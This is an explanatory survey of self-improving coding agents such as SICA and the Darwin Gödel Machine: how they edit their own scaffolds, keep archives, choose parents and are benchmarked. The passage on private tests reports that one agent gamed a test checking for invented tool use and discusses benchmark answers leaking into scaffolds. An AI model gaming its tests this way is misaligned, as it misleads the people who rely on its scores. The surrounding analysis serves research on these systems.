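# Coding agents that rewrite their own code and keep an archive of past versions: growth, risks and oversight

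## What self-improving coding agents are and where the idea comes from

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write software and also edits its own source code to get better at writing it. Researchers have built programs of roughly this kind since 2023. Several of them keep their earlier versions, along with those versions' test scores, to use in making the next edit. These agents attract interest because changing an agent's code is itself a programming job, so an agent that becomes a better programmer might also become better at changing itself, and its gains might then lead to further gains. This raises the questions of whether a program that edits itself and keeps its past versions could speed up the growth of AI capability, and whether people could still oversee it if it did.

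### The parts of a self-improving agent

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a coding agent as a language-model system that pursues software goals by acting in a development environment. It searches a project's files, changes some of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The agent is built on a foundation model, a large neural network that a company has already trained on a large amount of text and code. The scaffold is the ordinary program code around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists prompts, memory, tools and control logic as parts of the scaffold.

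One example is SICA, the agent described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). Its first version could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which was slow and required a lot of output from the model. Robeyns and colleagues instructed the agent to look through the records of its earlier versions, pick an improvement and implement it in its own code. It soon wrote itself editing tools that replace only a given range of lines or apply a list of differences. The next version started with these tools in its scaffold. The foundation model was frozen throughout, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by training, did not change.

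An evaluator, made up of tests and scoring code, measures whether each new version of the agent is better. In one of SICA's tests, the agent received a file from a real software project and had to turn it into the same file from the next revision. The evaluator scored how close it came. The score rose from 0.82 to 0.92 in two rounds of self-editing, fell back to 0.82 in the next round, and was 0.91 when the run ended. SICA saved every version and its scores in the archive, including versions that did worse.

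### Better solutions, better agents, better improvers

In November 2026, prompted by an estimate from the evaluation organisation METR that AI assistance had sped up research at Anthropic, Salvaggio (2026) asked in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. In Anthropic's case, it is a whole company, with its staff, computers and models. In SICA, it is at most a few thousand lines of scaffold around a model that doesn't change. Even for such a small system, people use "self-improvement" to mean three different achievements.

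An agent may improve a solution, for example by fixing a bug or finding a faster algorithm, without changing itself. Zhou and colleagues put AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches over candidate algorithms, in this category because the search changes the algorithms but not the system doing the searching. The distinction is not strict. Robeyns and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve's discoveries may speed up the training of the model it runs on.

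An agent may also improve its own ability to do tasks by keeping a change that helps with later ones, as SICA does with its editing tools. Zhou and colleagues count this as self-improvement only if the agent later uses the stored change and becomes more capable, reliable or efficient by doing so.

Improving the ability to improve agents is a stronger achievement than either. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "recursive" for it. A gain counts if it makes the system better at producing the next gain, which repeated optimisation alone does not show. They conclude from the literature that some systems have achieved this in limited settings, but that nobody has yet established reliable acceleration.

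The difference is easy to see in the notation of Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*. Let π be the policy by which an agent solves tasks, I the procedure that improves the policy, and r the score that the policy earns. A system with a fixed improver follows the rule

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ),

in which I carries no time index. The hundredth version gets the same mechanic as the first. A self-referential system, with g standing for its goal, follows

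(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g),

so that the improver is among its own outputs. Nothing in the second rule makes Iₜ₊₁ better than Iₜ, however. The score r measures the policy, that is, how well the agent solves tasks, and an edit that raises r could leave the improver no better or even damage it.

The field turned to coding agents mainly because editing their own code is itself a programming task, so a score on programming tasks may also reflect how well an agent can edit itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), whose *Darwin Gödel Machine* combines self-editing with an archive of coding agents, state this as a key assumption. It is plausible when the change is a better file editor, but less so when it is a trick that helps with only one kind of test question.

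### Good's argument and Schmidhuber's machine

The idea that such a process might run away is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

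Given Good's definition, his first inference is hard to fault, but the second needs more support than he gave it. A machine able to design a better successor might manage only a slightly better one, and each improvement might take more resources than the last, so progress could level off. How quickly each improvement leads to the next is an empirical question. Good's machine also surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, whereas a self-editing agent needs only to program well enough to change its own tools, so evidence about such agents bears on his conclusion only indirectly.

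Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His most famous sentence calls the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, including the epigraph to the survey by Ren and colleagues.

Good offered no algorithm, but Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, in the early 1980s, was among the first programs to attempt one. It stored its problem-solving rules of thumb as code, which it could rewrite and test. According to Ren and colleagues, the program depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and threw out the unproductive rules. In present terms, the user was a large part of the evaluator.

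*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) replaced the human with mathematical proof. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design with a formal measure of success, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. One part of its program acts on the world. Another part searches through candidate rewrites and tries to prove that they are worth making, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the measure of success and the program's initial code. The machine executes a rewrite only after it has proved that doing so now yields more expected reward than leaving the code as it is.

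If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so it has to prove that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources. A rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the measure of success, if the new measure is provably better by the standard of the old one.

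Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some helpful rewrites because it cannot prove that they help. This does not worry Schmidhuber, who argues that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. He also notes that some proofs should be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster one.

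Proving in advance that a change will help is even harder for agents that run on language models. Zhang and colleagues observe that whether more tools help a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms for how a network with billions of weights responds to a new instruction on tasks that nobody has posed yet, and no one has such axioms. Builders of agents therefore make the change first and test it afterwards. They give up the guarantee that a proof would provide, including its protection against getting stuck. A search that accepts only changes that raise the score can stop at a version that no single edit improves, even though much better versions exist.

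### Stepping stones

The best-known remedy for getting stuck comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that develops programs through variation and selection. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that a measure of progress towards a goal often fails to reward the intermediate steps that lead there. They gave the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart, the direct approach, tightens the trap. To get free, you have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. An intermediate result that scores poorly but is necessary for what follows is called a stepping stone. In their later book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman gave a historical example. The first computer ran on vacuum tubes, whose earlier history had nothing to do with computing.

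Their experiment used simulated robots in a maze. The conventional method selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. The alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and selected robots that finished where few had finished before. It scored a robot's end position x by its average distance from the k nearest positions on record,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the μᵢ are those k neighbours, drawn from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours that had been novel in their time. In a hard maze with dead ends near the exit, selection by closeness solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Random selection managed 4. Novelty search solved it in 39.

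These striking results depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened it so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the conventional method. A robot could then behave in endless new ways without learning anything about mazes. The space of possible programs seems more like the open maze than the closed one, which is a reason for designers of coding agents to keep using a test score. These designers have borrowed the archive and the more general aim of open-ended search, which is to keep finding new and varied results instead of converging on one. But they use the archive differently. Lehman and Stanley used theirs to judge whether a behaviour was new, while an archive of agents holds working programs from which later programs can take ideas or code.

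### The first language-model systems

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short "improver", a program that asks a language model for better versions of some piece of code and returns the version that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here L is the frozen model and û is the average score of the programs that an improver produces. Unlike most of its successors, STOP therefore directly measures how well an improver improves programs. With GPT-4 as the model, average results on a puzzle about noisy data rose over the first rounds. An improver evolved on that puzzle also did well on others. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it reached 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made the results worse. Zelikman and colleagues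 declined to call this full recursive self-improvement because the model never changed. STOP passes on only its latest improver and keeps no archive of earlier ones.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), made the opposite choice on both counts. In their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a "meta agent" writes new task-solving agents, tests them and adds each one to an archive that it consults before writing the next. The meta agent never edits itself. On a set of visual grid puzzles, the best design combined ideas about feedback that had first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which scored highly at the time. This is among the clearest examples of stepping stones in the early systems, although it comes from a single search and Hu and colleagues traced the ancestry afterwards by inspecting the designs. *SwarmAgentic* (2025), which presents a competing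 method, argues that because each prompt must include every earlier design in full, the growing archive fills the model's context window and impairs its reasoning.

Gödel Agent, the system behind the two formulas above, takes its name from Schmidhuber's machine but does not use proofs. It reads and rewrites its own code in memory as it runs, including the code that decides on rewrites. It keeps one current version and no archive. Yin and colleagues compared it with Meta Agent Search, using GPT-3.5 to run the resulting agents. On a benchmark of school mathematics, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% and Meta Agent Search scored 53.4%. Gödel Agent also led on the three other benchmarks, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

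SICA has both an editable improver and an archive. In each round, the version with the best result so far edits its own code. The result combines test score, cost and running time.

| System | What does the editing | Can the improver change? | Archive of earlier versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | The improver program itself | Yes | No |
| ADAS, Meta Agent Search (2024) | A separate meta agent | No | Yes |
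| Gödel Agent (2024) | The running agent | Yes | No |
| SICA (2025) | The best version so far | Yes | Yes |

Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. With only 50 tasks, each score has a sampling error of up to seven percentage points, so small changes between neighbouring rounds mean little, but the overall rise is too large to be explained by sampling error. Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement on hard mathematics and science questions. The agent mostly passed those questions to o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets when it worked alone, while the agent as a whole averaged 76%. The researchers suspect that the added scaffolding sometimes interrupted the model's own reasoning. Scaffold edits evidently help when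 the model lacks good tools, but may not help when it already does well without them.

SICA's rule for choosing the editor also limits how it can use its archive. A low-scoring version with a good idea stays in the archive, where later versions can read about it, but it gets no descendants unless it becomes the top scorer. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets weaker versions have descendants too.

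## How an agent rewrites its own code and is tested: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single coding agent that Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept simple. The agent's scaffold gives the foundation model two tools. One runs commands in a terminal, and the other displays and edits only whole files, so the model has to write out an entire file to change one line. In the main experiment, from spring 2025, this agent and its descendants produced 80 new versions. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems that Robeyns and colleagues also used for SICA, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

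### One round of the loop

The archive holds every working agent produced so far and its score. The program begins each round by picking a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then receives the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the log of its attempt, the code it submitted and the test results. o1 must propose one detailed plan to improve the agent's general coding ability, not a plan that suits only a single problem or project. It has to write the plan as an "issue", the kind of request that programmers post on the code-hosting site GitHub when they want a bug fixed or a feature added. SWE-bench tasks also consist of such issues, so the parent receives the plan as an ordinary benchmark task, except that it has to change its own code.

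The parent works in a sandbox and makes the change in a copy of its code, which becomes the child. Because a self-edit can easily break something, the child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive goes on to another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350.

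In outline, the procedure is short:

```
archive = { (base_agent, its score) }
repeat until 80 children exist:
    parent = pick(archive)
    plan   = diagnose(parent, a task it failed)   # o1 proposes one change
    child  = parent.modify(parent, plan)          # the parent edits its own code
    score  = test(child)                          # 10 tasks, then 60, then 200
    if child runs and can still edit code:
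        add (child, score) to archive
```

The last condition does not mention the score, so a child that does worse than its parent still joins the archive.

### Why better coding might mean better self-editing

The loop is recursive because each parent modifies its own code to create a child, which can then become a parent and make the next edit with whatever tools and workflow it has inherited or gained. In ADAS, by contrast, the meta agent that designs new agents stays fixed.

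Zhang and colleagues' key assumption is that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. This fits SWE-bench fairly well. To resolve one of its issues, an agent must find the relevant files in an unfamiliar codebase and change them without breaking anything else, and adding a feature to its own scaffold takes much the same skills. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, goes further in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. It presents higher scores as meaning that the system "has also gotten better at improving itself".

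An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but it cannot change the foundation model, the benchmark, the scoring, or the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive rules fixed because their computing budget was limited. In the code they released, one file runs the outer loop and another contains the initial agent.

The diagnosis by o1 also happens outside the agent, so the process is less recursive than the name "self-improving" suggests. A parent that has become a better programmer may carry out o1's plan more competently, but its skill doesn't help o1 choose what to improve. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself. They used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time. *Hyperagents* (2026), which builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets agents also edit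 the procedure that generates modifications.

The assumption is harder to defend for the second benchmark, Polyglot. Its tasks cover C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and most require writing a solution from scratch in a single file. A self-modification, like a SWE-bench task, more often means changing existing code. Zhang and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) for all the self-modifications but ran the agents on OpenAI's o3-mini during the Polyglot tests. A Polyglot score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, while the next self-modification depends on how well it works with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New).

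### The path to the best agent

Six successive changes lead from the base agent to the best one on SWE-bench:

1. The agent checks its own solution before submitting it. If the solution is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, up to a limit of three attempts.
2. The file viewer can show a chosen range of lines.
3. A new editing command replaces one passage of text with another. It refuses to act if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. The command that overwrote whole files disappears.
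4. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window, the agent summarises the older part and carries on.
5. The agent writes up to three candidate solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each one, and asks a model to pick the best.
6. Each new attempt starts with a record of the earlier attempts and their test results. The model now picks a winner only when several candidates tie for the best test score.

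These are sensible engineering changes, and SICA had written itself similar editing tools. The third change was the most fruitful. Agent 24 in the run, which introduced it, scored 40.5%, and a large group of later agents descended from it. Agent 6 had also tried to edit files in smaller pieces, but scored only 23.3%. It kept the old command and added options for inserting, deleting or replacing lines and words, along with a check that blocked an edit if the file changed too much. Agent 24's simpler implementation of nearly the same idea worked far better. Because the search could go back to other agents and try again, the poor first implementation did not prevent a better one later.

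The path also includes two agents that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. Both times, further changes along the same line produced an agent that outscored all its predecessors. Under SICA's rule, neither lower-scoring agent would have had descendants. Zhang and colleagues treat them as stepping stones in Lehman and Stanley's sense.

The dips may have been partly bad luck. When an agent that can solve a third of such problems is tested on 60 of them, its score has a standard error of about six percentage points, so it may well score below a parent that is no better. If so, the archive was still useful as protection against measurement error, because it kept a good agent that an unlucky test would otherwise have eliminated. But the dips would not then show that the search had to go through a worse design to reach a better one.

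On Polyglot, the best agent gained similar features. It makes up to three attempts, reviewing the test output from each one before trying again. Its editor can show a range of lines, replace or insert text, and undo the last edit. A later change let it extract the names of failed tests and the error messages from the output of different programming languages.

### Scores, controls and cost

The best SWE-bench agent's 50.0% comes from the set of 200 tasks. On the same tasks and with the same model, OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, scored 51.0%. The search started from a much weaker agent and produced one that scored roughly as well as an agent built by human developers. On 50 Polyglot tasks the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, and on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. That put the agent well ahead of Aider, a popular agent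 whose developers had spent over a year testing it against Polyglot.

Newer agents have since surpassed these scores. By August 2026, mini-SWE agent, a simple scaffold, averaged 89.05% on SWE-bench Verified across four models, according to *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026). Scaffolds still matter. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, mini-SWE agent scored 76.35% and the more complex OpenCode scored 79.33%. But a newer model with basic tools can solve most of the problems that the Darwin Gödel Machine needed 80 rounds of scaffold changes to solve.

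The comparisons with control runs remain more informative because they concern the loop itself. In one control, the base agent makes every edit, no matter which agent is the parent. In another, the archive holds only the newest working agent. A third imitates SICA by always picking the top scorer as the parent.

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
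| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Base agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest working agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress. That run is a weak baseline, however, because it continues from the newest working version even when that version is much worse than the one before, where a programmer would return to the earlier one. The run that always modifies the top-scoring version is a fairer test of what lower-scoring parents contribute, and the full system finished about 10 points ahead of it on SWE-bench.

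The run in which the base agent made every edit tests the effect of recursion. It improved early and then levelled off. Since it used the same archive and the same rule for choosing parents as the full system, the 11-point gap between them is evidence that the better agents were also better editors. The share of new agents that could still edit code supports this: it was 51.3% in the full run and 32.5% when the base agent made every edit. But the share was also 32.5% in the run without an archive, where agents did edit themselves. Self-editing evidently helped preserve the ability to edit code only when the search could also return to agents that were good at editing.

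It is harder to tell how much of the gap reflects a continuing series of gains. The fixed editor had to use the base agent's whole-file editing tool throughout. One early improvement to that tool, passed on to all later agents, could explain much of the difference.

The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while the two main controls, one with a fixed editor and one without an archive, cost about $10,000 each. Most of the money goes to testing. If about 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, testing them on 60 tasks each, at $350 per agent, would alone cost over $14,000, so a run that produces more working agents will cost more. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. This is a fair answer for the fixed-editor run, whose progress had already tapered off, but nobody has compared the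 versions at equal cost. Polyglot is far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks with o3-mini.

The best agents also use more computation on each task. The best agent on SWE-bench writes up to three solutions and chooses among them, while the base agent writes one. None of the controls gave the base agent three tries and a way to choose among them, so the scores mix the effects of better tools and more computation.

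### Other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues ran the base agent and the best agent from each benchmark with another model, keeping each scaffold the same. If the agents had only learned tricks that suited one model, their advantage should disappear.

| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Base agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
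| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the improvements carried over well to a newer model than the one used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the base agent but reached 59.5% in the improved one, so the base agent's scaffold was clearly limiting the model's performance.

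On Polyglot, by contrast, the improved scaffold added little more than one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues count these figures as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but such small gains are weak evidence. The table also shows that replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unmodified base agent raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the whole search had achieved. Much of what the Polyglot run found probably addressed o3-mini's particular difficulties with the base agent's tools.

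Improvements also transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the other way. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the base agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the base agent, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Learning to make careful changes across a large codebase apparently helps with small exercises more than the reverse.

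Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. In the other languages, the resulting agent did about as well as the agent from the full search and far better than the base agent. The gains were therefore not specific to Python, which is unsurprising because the changes concern editing files and learning from failed attempts.

### Noise, luck and the private tests

Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times. The best agents averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result was no fluke. The researchers report no repeats of the expensive SWE-bench run or of the controls, so each gap of 10 or 11 points on SWE-bench comes from comparing one run with another. The outcome of such a search can depend on a single lucky edit, such as the text-replacement command, and without repeats it is impossible to know how often the fixed-editor version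 would have found something equally good.

Individual scores are noisy too. For an agent that solves 40% of such tasks in the long run, the standard error is about 15 points on 10 tasks, 6 points on 60 and 3.5 points on 200. Even on the full SWE-bench Verified, the same agent's score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which is based on 60,000 recorded attempts. The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is too large for this noise to explain, but the noise does affect the ranking of agents within the archive, where a few points can separate one candidate parent from another.

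A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores also tends to pick an agent that was lucky. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) showed this for automated searches that design scaffolds for competition mathematics. The winning scaffolds lost much of their apparent accuracy on new problems, and every search method did worse there than a simple majority vote over several answers. The paper did not test the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its Polyglot results follow the same pattern. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the base agent scored 14.0% and the best agent 38.0%. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%, so about two thirds of the gain remained.

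The SWE-bench result has no such check, because the search used all 200 tasks behind the 50.0% score. According to the task lists in the paper's appendix, these tasks come from only three Python projects, with about three quarters from the web framework Django. The score on the whole benchmark may be somewhat lower, and the near tie with OpenHands may make the evolved agent look better than it is, because the search selected it using those same tasks.

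The diagnosis step may also inflate the scores. Besides the logs, the prompt gave o1 the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which decide whether a solution counts. The agent under test never saw these tests, but information from them could reach it indirectly, because o1 reads the tests and writes a plan, the parent builds the plan into its code, and the child then attempts the same task. In the crudest case, the child's scaffold would contain the answers.

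Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of it, although in a separate experiment an agent did game a test that checked for invented tool use. The six changes that led to the best agent also contain no answers to particular tasks. A milder leak is harder to rule out, because a general plan can still happen to suit the tests that o1 has just read. The best evidence that any such effect was small is that the SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, whose tasks were not used in its search. Running the search again without showing o1 the private tests would settle the question, but it would cost another $22,000.

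These checks all concern the scores, but the key assumption, that agents with higher scores are better at producing improved agents, needs a separate test. The most direct one would have been to give an early and a late agent the same self-modification task and compare the results, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA match the later success of an agent's lineage. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 across two benchmarks, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Their own measure, which pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, reached 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other.

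Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and part of its advantage may be statistical. Pooled results rest on more tests, and noise in a single agent's score lowers any measured correlation, even if the underlying link is strong. Still, the search can use only the noisy score. On this evidence, agents that code better tend to have more successful descendants, but the tendency is too weak to make a high score a good guide to which agent should make the next edit.

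## How the archive decides which past agents to build on

The Darwin Gödel Machine nevertheless uses that score, along with the number of children an agent already has, to pick every parent. Each pick leads to an edit and, if the child works, about $350 of testing on SWE-bench. A better rule for picking parents could therefore save money and produce better agents.

### Scores and children

*Hyperagents* prints the rule in full, in a version that differs slightly from the original. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

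w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where m is the mean of the three highest scores in the archive. The agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor follows an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the score is exactly m. The second factor halves the weight of an agent with one child and cuts it to a third for an agent with two.

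Suppose the archive holds four agents. The mean of the top three scores is 0.45.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 15% |
| B | 0.45 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 30% |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 46% |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 9% |

SICA's rule would always pick A, the best agent. Here, C, the third-best, is the most likely parent, three times as likely to be picked as A. If C then produces a working child, its weight falls to 0.19 and B becomes more likely to be picked than C. D, which scores 30 points below A, is still picked about once in eleven selections.

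Among the archive's highest-scoring agents, the number of children matters more than the score. An agent with one child always has a weight below one half, the weight of a childless agent at the midpoint, because the score factor never reaches 1. The score matters more far below the midpoint, where seven extra points roughly double an agent's weight.

Spreading edits across parents in this way helps when several run at once. *Organon* (2026) is a system whose agents rewrite their own search rules. In one run, a rule that favoured the best parent without children sent five of seven attempts to the same parent, and none of them improved it.

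The formula also has no term for how good an agent's descendants are, although *Hyperagents* describes the rule as favouring agents that "generate strong descendants". It counts only children that work, and each one lowers the parent's weight. An agent whose edits always break its own code therefore keeps its full weight, however many times it fails.

Zhang and colleagues' original rule used a fixed midpoint and excluded agents with perfect scores. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), a reanalysis of the system's public logs, gives the midpoint as 0.5. For the four agents above, using the original rule changes the chances of being chosen by at most two percentage points. It would matter more in an archive with higher-scoring agents. With a midpoint of 0.5, agents scoring 0.80 and 0.90 have score factors of 0.95 and 0.98, so the difference in their scores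 would barely affect which one is chosen. A midpoint that rises with the best scores avoids this problem.

### Judging a parent by its lineage

Wang and colleagues object to using an agent's own score at all when choosing which agents to build on, because a high-scoring agent may have weak descendants and a mediocre one may start a line that keeps improving. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. They take the term from the biologist Julian Huxley.

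The quantity they would like to know is the agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. It is the performance to be expected from the best member of the clade at the end of the search, if the search modifies this agent now:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ].

Here U is an agent's true success rate, and the maximum runs over all agents a′ that will belong to the clade of a when the budget runs out. Nobody can observe this during the search, since most of those agents do not exist yet. The program estimates it from the tests so far:

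estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / tests in the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 21 each. Agent B passes 24, but its two children pass 30 and 33. A's clade has passed 72 of 180 tests, or 40%, and B's 87 of 180, or 48%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. The rule in *Hyperagents* would pick A about twice as often as B, because both have two children and A has the higher score.

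The estimate is an average, although CMP concerns the best member. A clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones could therefore get a low estimate. The program reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. If the excellent agent has passed 60 of 100 tests and five poor siblings have passed 1 of 5 each, the pooled rate is 52%. If every agent had taken 100 tests at the same pass rates, it would be about 27%. A limit that is harder to avoid is that the estimate for a new agent, which has no descendants, is just its own test score.

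The clade estimate correlated much more strongly with the later success of an agent's lineage than the scores that guide the older systems did. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.778 for the clade estimate, 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores and 0.444 for SICA's. The clade estimate did better even though Wang and colleagues had removed from it the tests most directly tied to the outcome.

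These figures give more weight to agents whose estimates rest on more tests. When every agent counts equally, the three correlations are 0.512, 0.406 and 0.444, a much smaller lead. On Polyglot the lead is large with either weighting. The comparison also favors the clade estimate more than a real search would, because an agent with only one child has no test results left after the removals. The figure therefore covers only agents that the search had already modified at least twice.

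*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, supports the objection to scores, though not necessarily the remedy. The researchers applied the same editing process to the agents in four pools and measured how much their children improved. The top scorer did not produce the largest average improvement in any pool. However, a strong agent has less room to improve, so a smaller gain may still lead to the best child.

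The same study replayed decisions about which agents to keep and found that stricter admission rules can discard useful ones. This somewhat supports the Darwin Gödel Machine's policy of keeping every working child agent.

### Uncertain estimates and single tests

Even a good measure is unreliable when it rests on a handful of tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options of uncertain value. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

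Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)),

using the passes and failures of the whole clade. It then modifies the agent with the highest draw.

The Beta distribution shows which success rates are plausible given the results. With τ at 1, its standard deviation is 14 percentage points after 6 passes in 10 tests, but only 5 points after 60 passes in 100. A lineage with few tests therefore sometimes draws a high number and is chosen. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1, reaches 2 halfway through and keeps rising. This narrows the distributions, so the search explores less towards the end. In the example above, B would draw a higher number than A about 94% of the time with τ at 1 and about 99% of the time with τ at 2.

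The program also separates testing from expansion, which means making new agents. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it exists, even if it fails the first nine in a row. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one agent on one task at a time, and picks that agent by Thompson sampling on the agent's own results. It makes a new agent only when

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents,

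where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 24 agents after 200 tests and about 55 after 800, or some 15 tests per agent on average. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives 60 tests to every child that passes the first check on SWE-bench. For the same number of tests, the newer method can try far more edits, at the price of knowing less about each one.

Another change lets many processors make and test agents at once, without waiting for one another. This saves time but makes new agents look better than they are, because easy tasks usually finish first. Wang and colleagues observed that many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did worse, and that the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests. In a run of 800 tests, most agents are tested fewer than 50 times.

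At the end, to reduce the risk of picking an agent that scored well by luck, the program chooses the one with the highest pessimistic estimate, which is the success rate that the agent has a 99% chance of exceeding. An agent that passed 70 of 100 tests therefore ranks above one that passed 9 of 10, because the estimate is about 58% for the first and 53% for the second.

### What the theorem assumes

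The "Gödel" in the name refers to a theorem. Wang and colleagues prove that a program that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They make four main assumptions:

- Only the final agent counts, so nothing along the way earns a reward.
- Tests are repeatable. An agent's chance of passing a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
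- Proofs are free.
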